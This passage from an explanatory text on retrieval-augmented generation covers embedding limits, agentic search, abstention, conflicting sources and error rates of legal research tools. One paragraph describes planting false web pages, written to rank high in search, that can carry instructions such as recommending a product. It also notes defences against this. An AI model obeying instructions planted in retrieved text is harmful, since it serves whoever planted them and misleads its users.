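The user's words are often a poor search query. After asking about belvostat, the nurse might type "and over 75?", which doesn't mention the drug or the dose. A language model can use the conversation to rewrite this as "maximum daily dose of belvostat for patients over 75". It can also add synonyms, or split a question with several parts into separate searches.

In hypothetical document embeddings (HyDE), the model writes a short hypothetical answer, and the system searches with the embedding of that answer instead of the question. The answer may be wrong, but it resembles the passages in the collection more than a short question does. Kartal and colleagues report that HyDE helps with brief or informal questions. However, the hospital's model would write "40 mg" from its outdated weights, which could pull the search towards the old leaflet. Searching with the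 original question as well and merging the results gives some protection.

### What a single embedding cannot represent

Even a perfect embedding model has a mathematical limit. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) consider a user who might want any combination of k documents from a collection of n. For each combination, some question embedding must score those k documents above all the others by some margin, 2γ.

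Take two different combinations. Each contains a document that the other lacks, so the two question embeddings have to rank that pair of documents in opposite orders. To do so with the full margin, they must lie at least 2γ apart. All the embeddings have length 1, so they sit on the surface of a sphere, and only a limited number of points fit there at that spacing. The limit depends on d, the number of values in each embedding:

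C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of possible combinations. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, covering every pair takes at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 takes 425, and every set of 1,000 takes 3,296. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000. The real requirement is higher. When Weller and colleagues let a computer place the points freely, with no language involved, covering all pairs of 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, although the formula gives a minimum of 4. From these trials they estimate that embeddings of 1,024 numbers stop covering every pair at about 4 million documents.

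A test called LIMIT has 50,000 documents, each listing things that one person likes, and 1,000 questions, each asking who likes a particular thing. Each question has exactly two right documents, drawn from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair in that group. People would find this easy, but leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. BM25 was close to perfect. On a version with only the 46 documents, no embedding model found all the right ones even in its top 20.

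The models had enough dimensions to avoid these failures, since 46 documents need only 12 and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that the document embeddings are mostly usable and that the difficulty lies in embedding unfamiliar questions. The researchers left the document embeddings of 20 datasets unchanged and used the known answers to calculate a near-ideal embedding for each question. On nearly every dataset, these embeddings found at least 95% of the relevant documents, while the embeddings that real models produced for the same questions rarely found more than half. After further training on LIMIT, one model answered its training questions perfectly but found only 7% of the right documents for new ones.

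A working system with this problem will probably handle simple questions well, but return passages that meet only one condition when a question combines several. Keyword search helps if the question and the passage use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small LIMIT collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of the keyword method BM25 fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. Reading the documents directly also worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them at once, along with all 46 documents.

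Another option is to store one embedding per token instead of one per passage. Such a multi-vector model, of which ColBERT is the best known, finds the closest passage token for each question token and adds up the similarities:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

"Belvostat" in the question can then match "belvostat" in the passage directly, whatever else the passage covers. Wikum and colleagues trained a model of this type on LIMIT, and it found 99.8% of the right documents for new questions. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that for some ranking tasks, single embeddings must grow exponentially while multi-vector ones grow only polynomially. *NeoMME* (2026) cautions that such proofs and artificial tests do not show that multi-vector search is better at every task. Multi-vector search also needs more storage, since a 300-token passage with 128 numbers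 per token takes up 38,400 numbers, compared with 1,024 for a typical single embedding.

### Questions that need several passages

Many questions require more than one passage to answer. If a retriever finds each needed passage 80% of the time, and the searches succeed or fail independently, it will find all three passages for a question that requires three only 51% of the time (0.8³). Its success rate on single-passage questions therefore overstates how well it will do on these.

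Banerjee and colleagues measured how often a search finds all the facts needed to answer a question. They used 2,255 questions about news, each requiring two to four facts, and ranked 6,296 passages from 609 articles with an OpenAI embedding model. The top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. For questions that require an inference from facts in different articles, the latter figure was 8%. Even the top 100 passages contained all the needed facts for only 71% of the questions overall. A team that counts a search as successful when it finds any passage with a needed fact would report 82% and overlook the problem. The study used plain embedding search, without a reranker or keyword search, so a better retriever would probably find more of the facts.

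They then gave 50 of the questions to three models. With ten retrieved passages, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. With every source article supplied in full among 20 irrelevant ones, the scores were 86%, 82% and 78%. This comparison favours the full articles because the right ones are always included, so the gap shows how much accuracy is lost to imperfect search, not that long contexts are better in general. GPT-5 scored 60% even though the search had found all the facts for only 28% of these 50 questions, so it must have answered many from partial evidence, from its weights or by guessing.

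A second test on research papers was fairer, because search and full text drew on the same 11 papers. The overall scores were close because two opposite effects largely offset each other. On questions that the papers could answer, all five models scored higher with the full text, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. They abstained on 24% to 40% of those questions with retrieved paragraphs, compared with 13% to 18% with the full text. On the unanswerable questions, abstaining more often raised their scores. The pilot had only 38 answerable questions, but three open models showed the same pattern on 150. If a model often abstains on questions that the collection can answer, that is a sign that the search is missing passages.

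Retrieving more text can keep a search from missing evidence, but the amount needed can be very large. When Banerjee and colleagues hid the evidence for two-step questions in a million characters of book text, the search had to return more than 200,000 characters to guarantee that all the evidence was included.

They also tested how well models use the text supplied to them. Asking for citations raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the full news articles from 68% to 82%, but lowered the scores of two weaker open models by 21 and 27 points. Even with every article supplied, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave both a right answer and complete evidence for only 8% to 28% of the questions, often citing just one of the facts they needed. Models also did worse when the text contradicted common knowledge, for example by describing black coffee as made with milk. On such questions,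 GLM-5.2, an open model, fell from 79% to 72%, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%.

### Search by an agent

An agent, meaning a model that can call tools repeatedly, can search, read the results and search again for what is still missing, whereas a single search has to find everything at once. If a nurse asks which of a patient's three drugs needs a lower dose in kidney disease, the agent can look up each drug in turn. It can also try "ceiling" when "maximum" finds nothing, which makes up for the main weakness of keyword search. Several researchers have therefore asked whether agents need embeddings at all.

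*Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that had only command-line keyword tools with an ordinary RAG system that retrieved five passages by embedding. Both used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Across five document sets, the agent averaged 91% of the RAG system's score for correct answers. It matched RAG on a technical text about blockchain but reached only 80% of RAG's score on a collection of essays, where the wording varies more. On company filings full of tables, it beat RAG, with just over 30% correct against 24%. The title overstates these results, because the agent usually scored lower and had the advantage of repeated searches. Still, they show that a team can get most of the benefit of RAG without building an embedding index, which is useful when documents change every day.

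*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' results using embedding search and grep, an old command that lists every line matching a pattern. The agents answered 116 questions about long chat histories. They ran in different "harnesses", the software that gives a model its instructions and passes tool results back to it. In the first experiment, when search results went straight into the model's context, grep beat embedding search in all ten combinations of model and harness, by 1.7 to 23.3 points.

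A second experiment included the same full-history setting and got different results. Embedding search came out ahead in five of the nine combinations with complete figures. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much changed:

| Harness | Experiment | Grep | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos (custom-built) | First | 93.1% | 83.6% |
| Chronos (custom-built) | Second | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| Claude Code | First | 76.7% | 75.0% |
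| Claude Code | Second | 94.0% | 72.4% |

With 116 questions, a score near 77% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point jump in Claude Code's grep score. Chronos starts each question by giving the model the top 15 embedding results, apparently even in the grep condition, so its scores don't measure grep alone. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that the questions often ask for exact dates, counts or names, which suit keyword search.

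The effect of the harness is clearer. In the first experiment, moving Claude Opus 4.6 from Chronos to Claude Code lowered its grep score by 16 points, more than switching to embeddings did in either harness. GPT-5.4's grep score dropped from 93.1% to 55.2% when its harness wrote search results to a file that the model had to open, instead of showing them directly. When an agent fails, a team should read the log of its tool calls before replacing the search method.

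*Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found even less difference between tools. The same model searched program code using BM25, embeddings, a switch that chose between those two, and unrestricted command-line search. Its exact-match scores differed by at most about 0.04, and the samples were too small to show which tool was better. The limiting factor was which file the model chose, and how it had found the candidates mattered little.

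*A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent both keyword and embedding search tools, which return only the matching sentences, and a third tool that opens the full passage. This is small-to-big retrieval with the model choosing what to open. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several facts, GPT-5-mini answered 53% correctly with ordinary RAG, 66% as an agent with embedding search alone and 74% with all three tools. Removing keyword search lowered its score by only 1.5 points, while removing embedding search lowered it by 4.7.

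The agents differed most in how much text they retrieved. The agent with embedding search alone retrieved about 56,000 tokens per question, while the one with three tools retrieved about 5,700, close to ordinary RAG. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained less, rising from 39% with ordinary RAG to 46% with all the tools. Raising the limit from 5 steps to 20 improved GPT-5-mini's results by about 8%, but each step takes time because it requires another call to the model.

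Du and colleagues read 100 of the agent's wrong answers on MuSiQue. The answer was missing from the collection in only 6 cases, and the agent gave up in 3. They attributed 82 to errors in the chain of reasoning. In about 40% of those, the agent had opened a passage containing the answer but was misled by something else it read.

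## Getting the model to answer from the passages

A model can have the right passage in its context and still give a wrong answer. It may follow a worse passage, answer from its weights instead, or make a mistake it would not make with a shorter text. These errors arise partly from how the system combines the retrieved text with what the model learned in training.

### How the first RAG system combined passages

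The method got its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a small language model to answer questions with the help of five or ten of them. The model read the question together with one passage at a time, and the system then took a weighted average of the results. Each passage z had a passage weight p(z|x), which was higher the better its embedding matched that of the question x. In the version called RAG-Sequence, the probability of an answer y with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on is

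p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) · Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The product is the probability of the whole answer if the model is given only passage z. The sum adds these probabilities across the passages, each multiplied by its passage's weight.

Suppose a nurse asks about belvostat, and the search gives the new guide page a passage weight of 0.7 and the old leaflet 0.3. The model gives "20 mg" a probability of 0.9 when it reads the new page and 0.1 when it reads the leaflet. The total probability of "20 mg" is 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.66. If the two weights were swapped, the total would be 0.34, and the system would probably answer 40 mg.

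The second version, RAG-Token, takes the average afresh at every token:

p(y|x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z|x) · p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

For a one-token answer, the two formulas give the same result. They differ when an answer needs facts from two passages. Say the first passage (weight 0.7) contains only the dose and the second (weight 0.3) only the kidney warning, and treat each fact as one token. Each passage gives its own fact a probability of 0.9 and the other fact 0.1. RAG-Sequence gives the complete answer a probability of 0.7 · 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09, because neither passage contains both facts. RAG-Token gives it 0.66 · 0.34, or about 0.22.

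On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence got 44.5% of the answers exactly right with a language model of 400 million weights, compared with 34.5% for a closed-book model with 11 billion. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% of the questions correctly, so it was also drawing on its own weights. Lewis and colleagues saw this in a sentence about Hemingway. The passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* dominated when the system wrote "Sun", but no passage dominated for the rest of the title. The language model could complete the title by itself once it had the first two words.

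### Passages in the prompt

Most systems today simply place all the passages in the prompt, one after another, along with the question and some instructions. The model reads everything together, and the combining happens in attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. For token i, the model computes a weight for every earlier token j:

attention weight = e^(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ e^(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

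Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the model computes from the two tokens. The model mixes information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights, many times in each layer.

Reading the passages together lets the model compare them, for instance to notice that one page is newer than another, which a system that reads them one at a time cannot do. But the retriever's scores now affect only which passages are included and in what order, and no single number any longer measures how much each passage contributed to the answer.

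The layout of the passages can also affect accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025) asked small models to look up one entry in a list of made-up identifiers. Replacing the hyphens in the identifiers with ampersands reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 81% to 10%. That model dates from 2023 and none of the others tested was larger, so current models are probably much less sensitive to layout. Still, trying two or three layouts on the test set takes little work.

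Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, examined how passages affect a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer computes for the last token of the prompt. The final layer's hidden state determines the first token of the answer. Yeh and Li compared three kinds of document: relevant ones, which contained or supported the answer; distracting ones, which were close to the question in meaning but did not help to answer it; and random ones, which came from a search on a different question.

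Random documents moved the hidden state furthest from its position with no document, and the model abstained more often when the shift was larger. In Llama 4, random documents were distinguishable by layer 23, while relevant and distracting ones still overlapped around layer 35 and were not fully separate even at the final layer. This fits what users see when they ask about doses, since a model easily filters out a page about car parking but has trouble filtering out one about the dose of a similar drug.

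With a relevant document, the final hidden state stayed close to its position without any document. Yeh and Li conclude that the late layers rely more on the model's own knowledge than on the retrieved text. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. When Gemma 3 27B was given a relevant document for quiz questions it had got wrong without one, it answered 65% of them correctly, so the document's content clearly affected its answers. The position of the hidden state may mostly reflect whether the model is about to answer or decline. In base models, which seldom decline, the hidden state hardly moved.

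### When the passages do not contain the answer

If a search fails, the model should abstain or say what is missing. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models do this. They call the context sufficient if it contains enough information to construct a plausible answer. A page with belvostat's general maximum dose is relevant to a question about patients over 75, but it isn't sufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to determine which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. But the old leaflet is sufficient for the dose question, even though it is wrong. The definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a team can apply it to live questions.

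Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Labeling the cases by whether the context contains the reference answer matched on 81%, and this method requires having the reference answer.

The models abstained less often when given retrieved passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages but only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of that drop is welcome, since retrieval lets a model answer more questions correctly. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages didn't contain enough information, apparently because related text made them more confident.

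The obvious remedy is to block every answer for which the context is insufficient. This would also remove many right answers, because the models were correct in 35% to 62% of these cases. Sometimes they knew the answer already, sometimes the passages supplied a missing link, and on yes-or-no questions they could guess. Joren and colleagues instead train a small formula to predict whether an answer is wrong:

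P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b · confidence + c · sufficient))

"Confidence" is the model's own estimate that its answer is right, "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and a, b and c come from past questions with known outcomes. The system withholds any answer whose predicted risk is above a chosen limit. A hospital can set a lower limit than a shopping site without changing the model. In the better cases, this method raised the share of right answers by 2% to 10% among the answers given, compared with using confidence alone. For one model on multi-step questions, it made no improvement. The tested models are from 2024, but the method works with any model that can output a confidence estimate.

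Models can also abstain too much. Yeh and Li took the quiz questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly closed-book and asked them again with one document each:

| Document supplied | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

When given a random document, the model declined nearly every question that it could answer from its weights. The base version, before post-training, still answered 89.4% correctly. A hospital may well prefer the cautious behaviour, since it has little use for an answer without a source. For a general assistant, however, a search with poor results can be worse than no search. In the log, this problem appears as abstentions on common facts, next to passages on unrelated subjects.

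### Passages that distract from the right one

A search usually returns the right passage along with several near misses. Yeh and Li gave three models one relevant document and three distracting ones, on four sets of questions. On questions the models could already answer closed-book, accuracy fell by about 5 points on average, which roughly supports their conclusion that a single relevant document keeps performance largely intact. On questions the models could not answer closed-book, which are the reason for having a search, accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by 8 to 24 points and by 14 on average. When the three extra documents were random, the average loss was less than 3 points. Removing near misses is therefore more important than removing obviously irrelevant text.

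The effect can be much larger. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 questions for *SealQA* for which a web search returns misleading or useless pages. In one test, they gave models a page that contains or implies the answer, mixed with 12, 20 or 30 pages that look relevant but do not help. When the right page came first, GPT-4o mini answered 24.0% of the questions correctly with 12 unhelpful pages, 6.3% with 20 and 3.9% with 30. The stronger GPT-4.1 mini fell only from 32.7% with 12 to 29.5% with 30. The prompts also grew from about 28,000 to 70,000 tokens, so length may account for part of the loss.

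The right page's position among the others made little difference. Earlier studies had found that models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt, so many engineers still put the best passages first and last. With newer models, checking the number of near misses is probably more important.

Removing near misses doesn't always prevent wrong answers. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which a model answered correctly from each of several passages alone but incorrectly when given them together. This happened with both GPT-4o and a small open model. When the model answers a question correctly from the gold passage alone but not in the full system, a team can add the other passages back one at a time until the error returns.

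### Passages that contradict the model or each other

When a passage contradicts the model's weights, either may be right. The research that Pham and colleagues review is mixed on which one models follow. Some studies found that models favour evidence that agrees with what they learned in training, while another found that they readily accept contrary evidence if it is coherent and convincing. One study found that models rely on their weights for common facts and on the supplied text for rare ones. If that holds generally, a false passage does most damage on obscure subjects, where the user is also least likely to notice the error.

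Lewis and colleagues showed early on what an outdated collection does. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date:

| Copy of Wikipedia | Right about 2016 | Right about 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the collection updated the answers without any change to the language model, but the old collection produced outdated answers just as reliably. As with the belvostat leaflet, a groundedness check would pass those answers, so the remedy is to keep the collection current and record its date.

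Someone may also plant a false passage. According to a study that Pham and colleagues cite, models choosing between sources give more weight to how closely a page matches the question than to signs of credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. A planted page that repeats the likely question and answers it directly could therefore rank high in the search and influence the model's answer. It could also contain instructions, for example to recommend a certain product, which the model receives in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. A hospital can protect itself fairly well by limiting who may edit the collection. A system that searches the open web can't control who edits the pages, so it needs to restrict its sources or check important claims against a second one.

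Conflicts between sources are common on the web, and Pham and colleagues tested models on them directly. They wrote questions whose search results either mix right and wrong answers or contain no right answer at all. The table gives the share of the 254 questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
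| GPT-5, high effort | 37.8% | 63.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 did worse with search because it got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. Its score fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, and rose from 0% to 5.4% on questions about events of 2025. Its search results were pasted into the prompt as text, whereas the two OpenAI models used ChatGPT's built-in search. GPT-4.1 also failed to improve when given pasted results, scoring 14.6%. The search method therefore probably explains part of the difference between the models.

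These questions are much harder than ordinary ones because the researchers revised each one until several models failed on it. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often search misleads a model in normal use. Even with unlimited use of Google, five researchers averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, and the best scored 64.0%. GPT-5 did about as well on the full set as the best person did on the sample, but it came out after the benchmark and may have been trained on some of the questions.

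Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. On the 111 hardest questions, o4-mini scored 6.3% at low effort, 5.4% at medium and 4.5% at high. Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can entangle a model further in misleading evidence. But the scores represent seven, six and five right answers, a difference too small to show a decline.

Search results without any right answer lowered scores slightly more than conflicting results did. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.1% when no result had the right answer and 12.5% when the results conflicted. This is a reason to tell the model that the passages may not contain the answer, as well as that they may disagree.

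### Accuracy lost to length alone

A long context can reduce accuracy even when it contains nothing misleading. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025), Du, Tian and colleagues inserted filler between the facts and the question in short mathematics, general-knowledge and programming problems. To check that the model could still find the facts, they first asked it to repeat them word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B repeated everything exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in solving the same problems fell by 24.2%.

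The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still fell by at least 7% in every task for the two small open models they tested. Placing the facts directly before the question did not prevent the loss either. Finally, they blocked the model's attention to the filler, so that it processed only the facts and the question, set far apart. Llama's accuracy on the general-knowledge problems still dropped from 62.8% to 41.7%. Du and colleagues suspect this happens because training gives models less practice with some token positions than with others.

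The larger commercial models of the time lost much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. The finding is a strong reason for caution with small models, which many organisations run on their own computers to keep data private. Teams using the best current models should measure the effect rather than assume it.

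In the proposed remedy, the model first copies out the parts of the text that bear on the question, then answers in a fresh prompt that contains only those parts and the question. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a test with many documents. The method requires a second call to the model, and anything the model fails to copy is lost. In the belvostat case, it might copy the 20 mg and leave out the condition that the patient's kidneys are healthy.

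### A few passages, many, or the whole document

With context windows of a million tokens, a hospital could put its entire drug guide into every prompt and do without a search. Shim and colleagues compared this approach with retrieval on documents of about 128,000 tokens. Some questions had answers in the document and some did not, in which case the model should refuse to answer. The table gives the average share of correct answers over three kinds of answerable question, and the share of unanswerable questions that the models refused:

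| Text supplied | Open models: right | Open models: refused | Closed models: right | Closed models: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 passages | 44% | 74% | 53% | 72% |
| Top 10 | 50% | 70% | 60% | 64% |
| Top 25 | 50% | 65% | 68% | 56% |
| Top 50 | 51% | 61% | 69% | 53% |
| Whole document | 42% | 50% | 74% | 58% |

The open models, which had 3 to 12 billion weights, gained little beyond ten passages and did worst with the whole document. The closed models, from OpenAI and Google, did best with the whole document, as one would expect if stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant text. But both groups were more likely to invent an answer to an unanswerable question with the whole document than with five passages. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar trade-off with research papers. A team that counts only the answerable questions would choose the whole document for a strong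 model and overlook the increase in invented answers.

Shim and colleagues also trained a small program, LDAR, to choose how much to supply for each question. It uses only the passages' similarity scores, not their text, to pick a range of the ranking, narrow if a few passages stand out and wide if none does. During training, choices that led the language model to a right answer became more likely. With LDAR, the closed models answered 80% correctly and refused 66% of the unanswerable questions, using about half the tokens of the whole document. The open models reached 61% and 64% with a quarter of the tokens.

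LDAR was trained on questions from the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage. On two other question sets, it beat supplying the whole document by only 2 to 4 points with the closed models. The researchers had to leave unanswerable questions out of the training because, when they included them, LDAR learned to supply either nothing or irrelevant passages, which made the language model refuse to answer. Any team that tunes its retrieval automatically could run into the same problem.

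A simpler option is to answer each question from either retrieved passages or the whole document. Self-Route tries retrieval first and supplies the whole document only if the model replies that it cannot answer. But if the document does not contain the answer, Self-Route makes a model that has correctly declined try again with the full text, where models are more likely to make something up.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Retrieve*, have a model decide beforehand, from the question and the document's title, type, length and opening lines. They call this Pre-Route and scored the answers from 0 to 4. With Qwen3-235B, a large open model, both choosing and answering, the results were:

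| Method | Score | Questions sent to the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 3.32 | 0% |
| Always the whole document | 3.46 | 100% |
| Self-Route | 3.39 | 41% |
| Pre-Route | 3.47 | 29% |

Pre-Route matched the whole document's score at a much lower cost. The average cost of a question is

cost = choice + share long · long answer + (1 − share long) · short answer

At the prices Chen and colleagues give, choosing between the retrieved passages and the whole document costs about 0.11 cents per question. Answering from the passages then costs roughly 0.08 cents, while processing a 100,000-token document costs 2.8 cents. With 29% of questions sent to the whole document, the average is about 1.0 cent per question, compared with 2.8 cents for always using the whole document and 1.2 cents for Self-Route.

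Pre-Route picked the better or cheaper option for only 72% of the questions with this model. Always retrieving would have done so for 66%, the share on which retrieval did at least as well as the whole document. Small models benefit even less from having a choice. Qwen3-1.7B scored 2.70 with retrieval and 2.13 with whole documents, so it should use retrieval every time.

When a collection is too large for any context window, the practical question is how many passages to supply. The hospital can run its 400 test questions with 5, 10, 25 and 50 passages, count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and choose the smallest number of passages after which the results stop improving. It should repeat the test when it changes models, because the best number for a small model may be far too low for a large one.

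### Instructions to the model

The easiest way to change how a model uses passages is to give it instructions in the prompt. Typically, the developer numbers the passages and tells the model to answer only from them, cite the supporting passage by number after each statement, and say so if the passages do not contain the answer. A careful developer also tells the model to report any disagreement between passages, with their dates, instead of silently choosing one.

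Asking for citations helps readers check an answer, but Banerjee and colleagues found that it can lower a weaker model's accuracy while raising a stronger one's. A citation also doesn't prove that the passage supports the statement, as the TREC assessments showed. Asking for a short quotation with each citation makes checking easier, because a simple program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the passage. A person or a model judge must still decide whether those words support the statement.

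An instruction to abstain works only as well as the model's judgement of what it can answer. On the closed-book AA-Omniscience test, GPT-6.2 Astra often guessed despite such an instruction. Self-Route relies on the same judgement. With Qwen3-30B in its reasoning mode, one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, Self-Route scored 3.10, lower than always retrieving (3.27) or always supplying the whole document (3.39). A separate check for sufficient context is safer because it does not depend on the answering model's assessment of its own answer.

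Restricting the model to the passages loses some correct answers even when the restriction works perfectly. Suppose the passages are insufficient for 100 of the hospital's 400 questions, and that without the restriction the model answers 40 of these correctly and 35 wrongly and abstains on 25. With the restriction, it abstains on all 100. The hospital loses 40 right answers and avoids 35 wrong ones, so the total used to calculate the penalised score changes by 35λ − 40. This change is positive if a wrong answer does more than about 1.14 times as much harm as a right one does good. The restriction is clearly worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but it may not be for an assistant that helps staff find the right form.

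## Measured error rates of retrieval systems in law, medicine and web search

A retrieval-augmented system can make errors in finding documents, in interpreting them, or in both. Researchers have measured the resulting error rates in commercial tools for lawyers, in medical question answering and in assistants that search the web. The rates differ widely, partly because the studies counted errors differently.

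### Legal research tools

Most American lawyers look up cases and statutes on LexisNexis or Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Between October 2023 and January 2024, both companies launched assistants that use RAG on their own databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools in spring 2024. They preregistered the study, filing their questions publicly before running them so that they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. Of the 202 questions, 80 were general legal research, including bar exam questions, and 70 depended on a particular place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

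Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as accurate if it was correct and had valid citations, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but had no citations. Another grader checked 48 answers and agreed with the first grade on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
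|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI has about the same error rate as Lexis+ AI when incomplete answers are counted, but a higher one when they are left out. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes, so it often finds nothing to base an answer on. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers contain more statements that can be wrong.

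All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval, but the study does not show how much of the improvement came from retrieval, because nobody outside the companies can switch off search in these products. With 202 questions, the margin of error is 5 to 7 percentage points.

Many of the errors involved real documents. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case for a rule when the court had held the opposite. In another answer, it presented a defendant's announcement as the court's ruling. It also stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. Ask Practical Law AI gave a standard for abortion cases that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, even though all three articles it cited discuss the change.

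Some errors were harder to check because they had no citation. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without naming the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case flagged as bad law.

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these with the answers to look for causes of errors. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61% respectively. A hallucination could have more than one cause, and the researchers could not see exactly which text reached the model. Still, LexisNexis appeared to have most to gain from better search, and Westlaw from a model that interpreted the retrieved cases more accurately.

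Search is difficult in law because a passage can closely match the question and still not apply. As *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues, whether a source supports a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. Text similarity measures none of these. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

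### The vendors' replies and later legal tests

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, because the company had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the "nearly zero" claim was about the untested Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

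Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask, and that the study included types of question they rarely or never ask. Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, with a third to settle disagreements, but the reply includes no questions or answers for outsiders to check. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower error rate than the study had found (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it also publicised the study for showing that its tool outperformed its rival's.

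The objection about question types is fair. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not claim that lawyers would see the same error rates in daily work. But they were testing whether RAG had solved the problem of inaccurate output, and even by Thomson Reuters' own figure, about one answer in ten is inaccurate.

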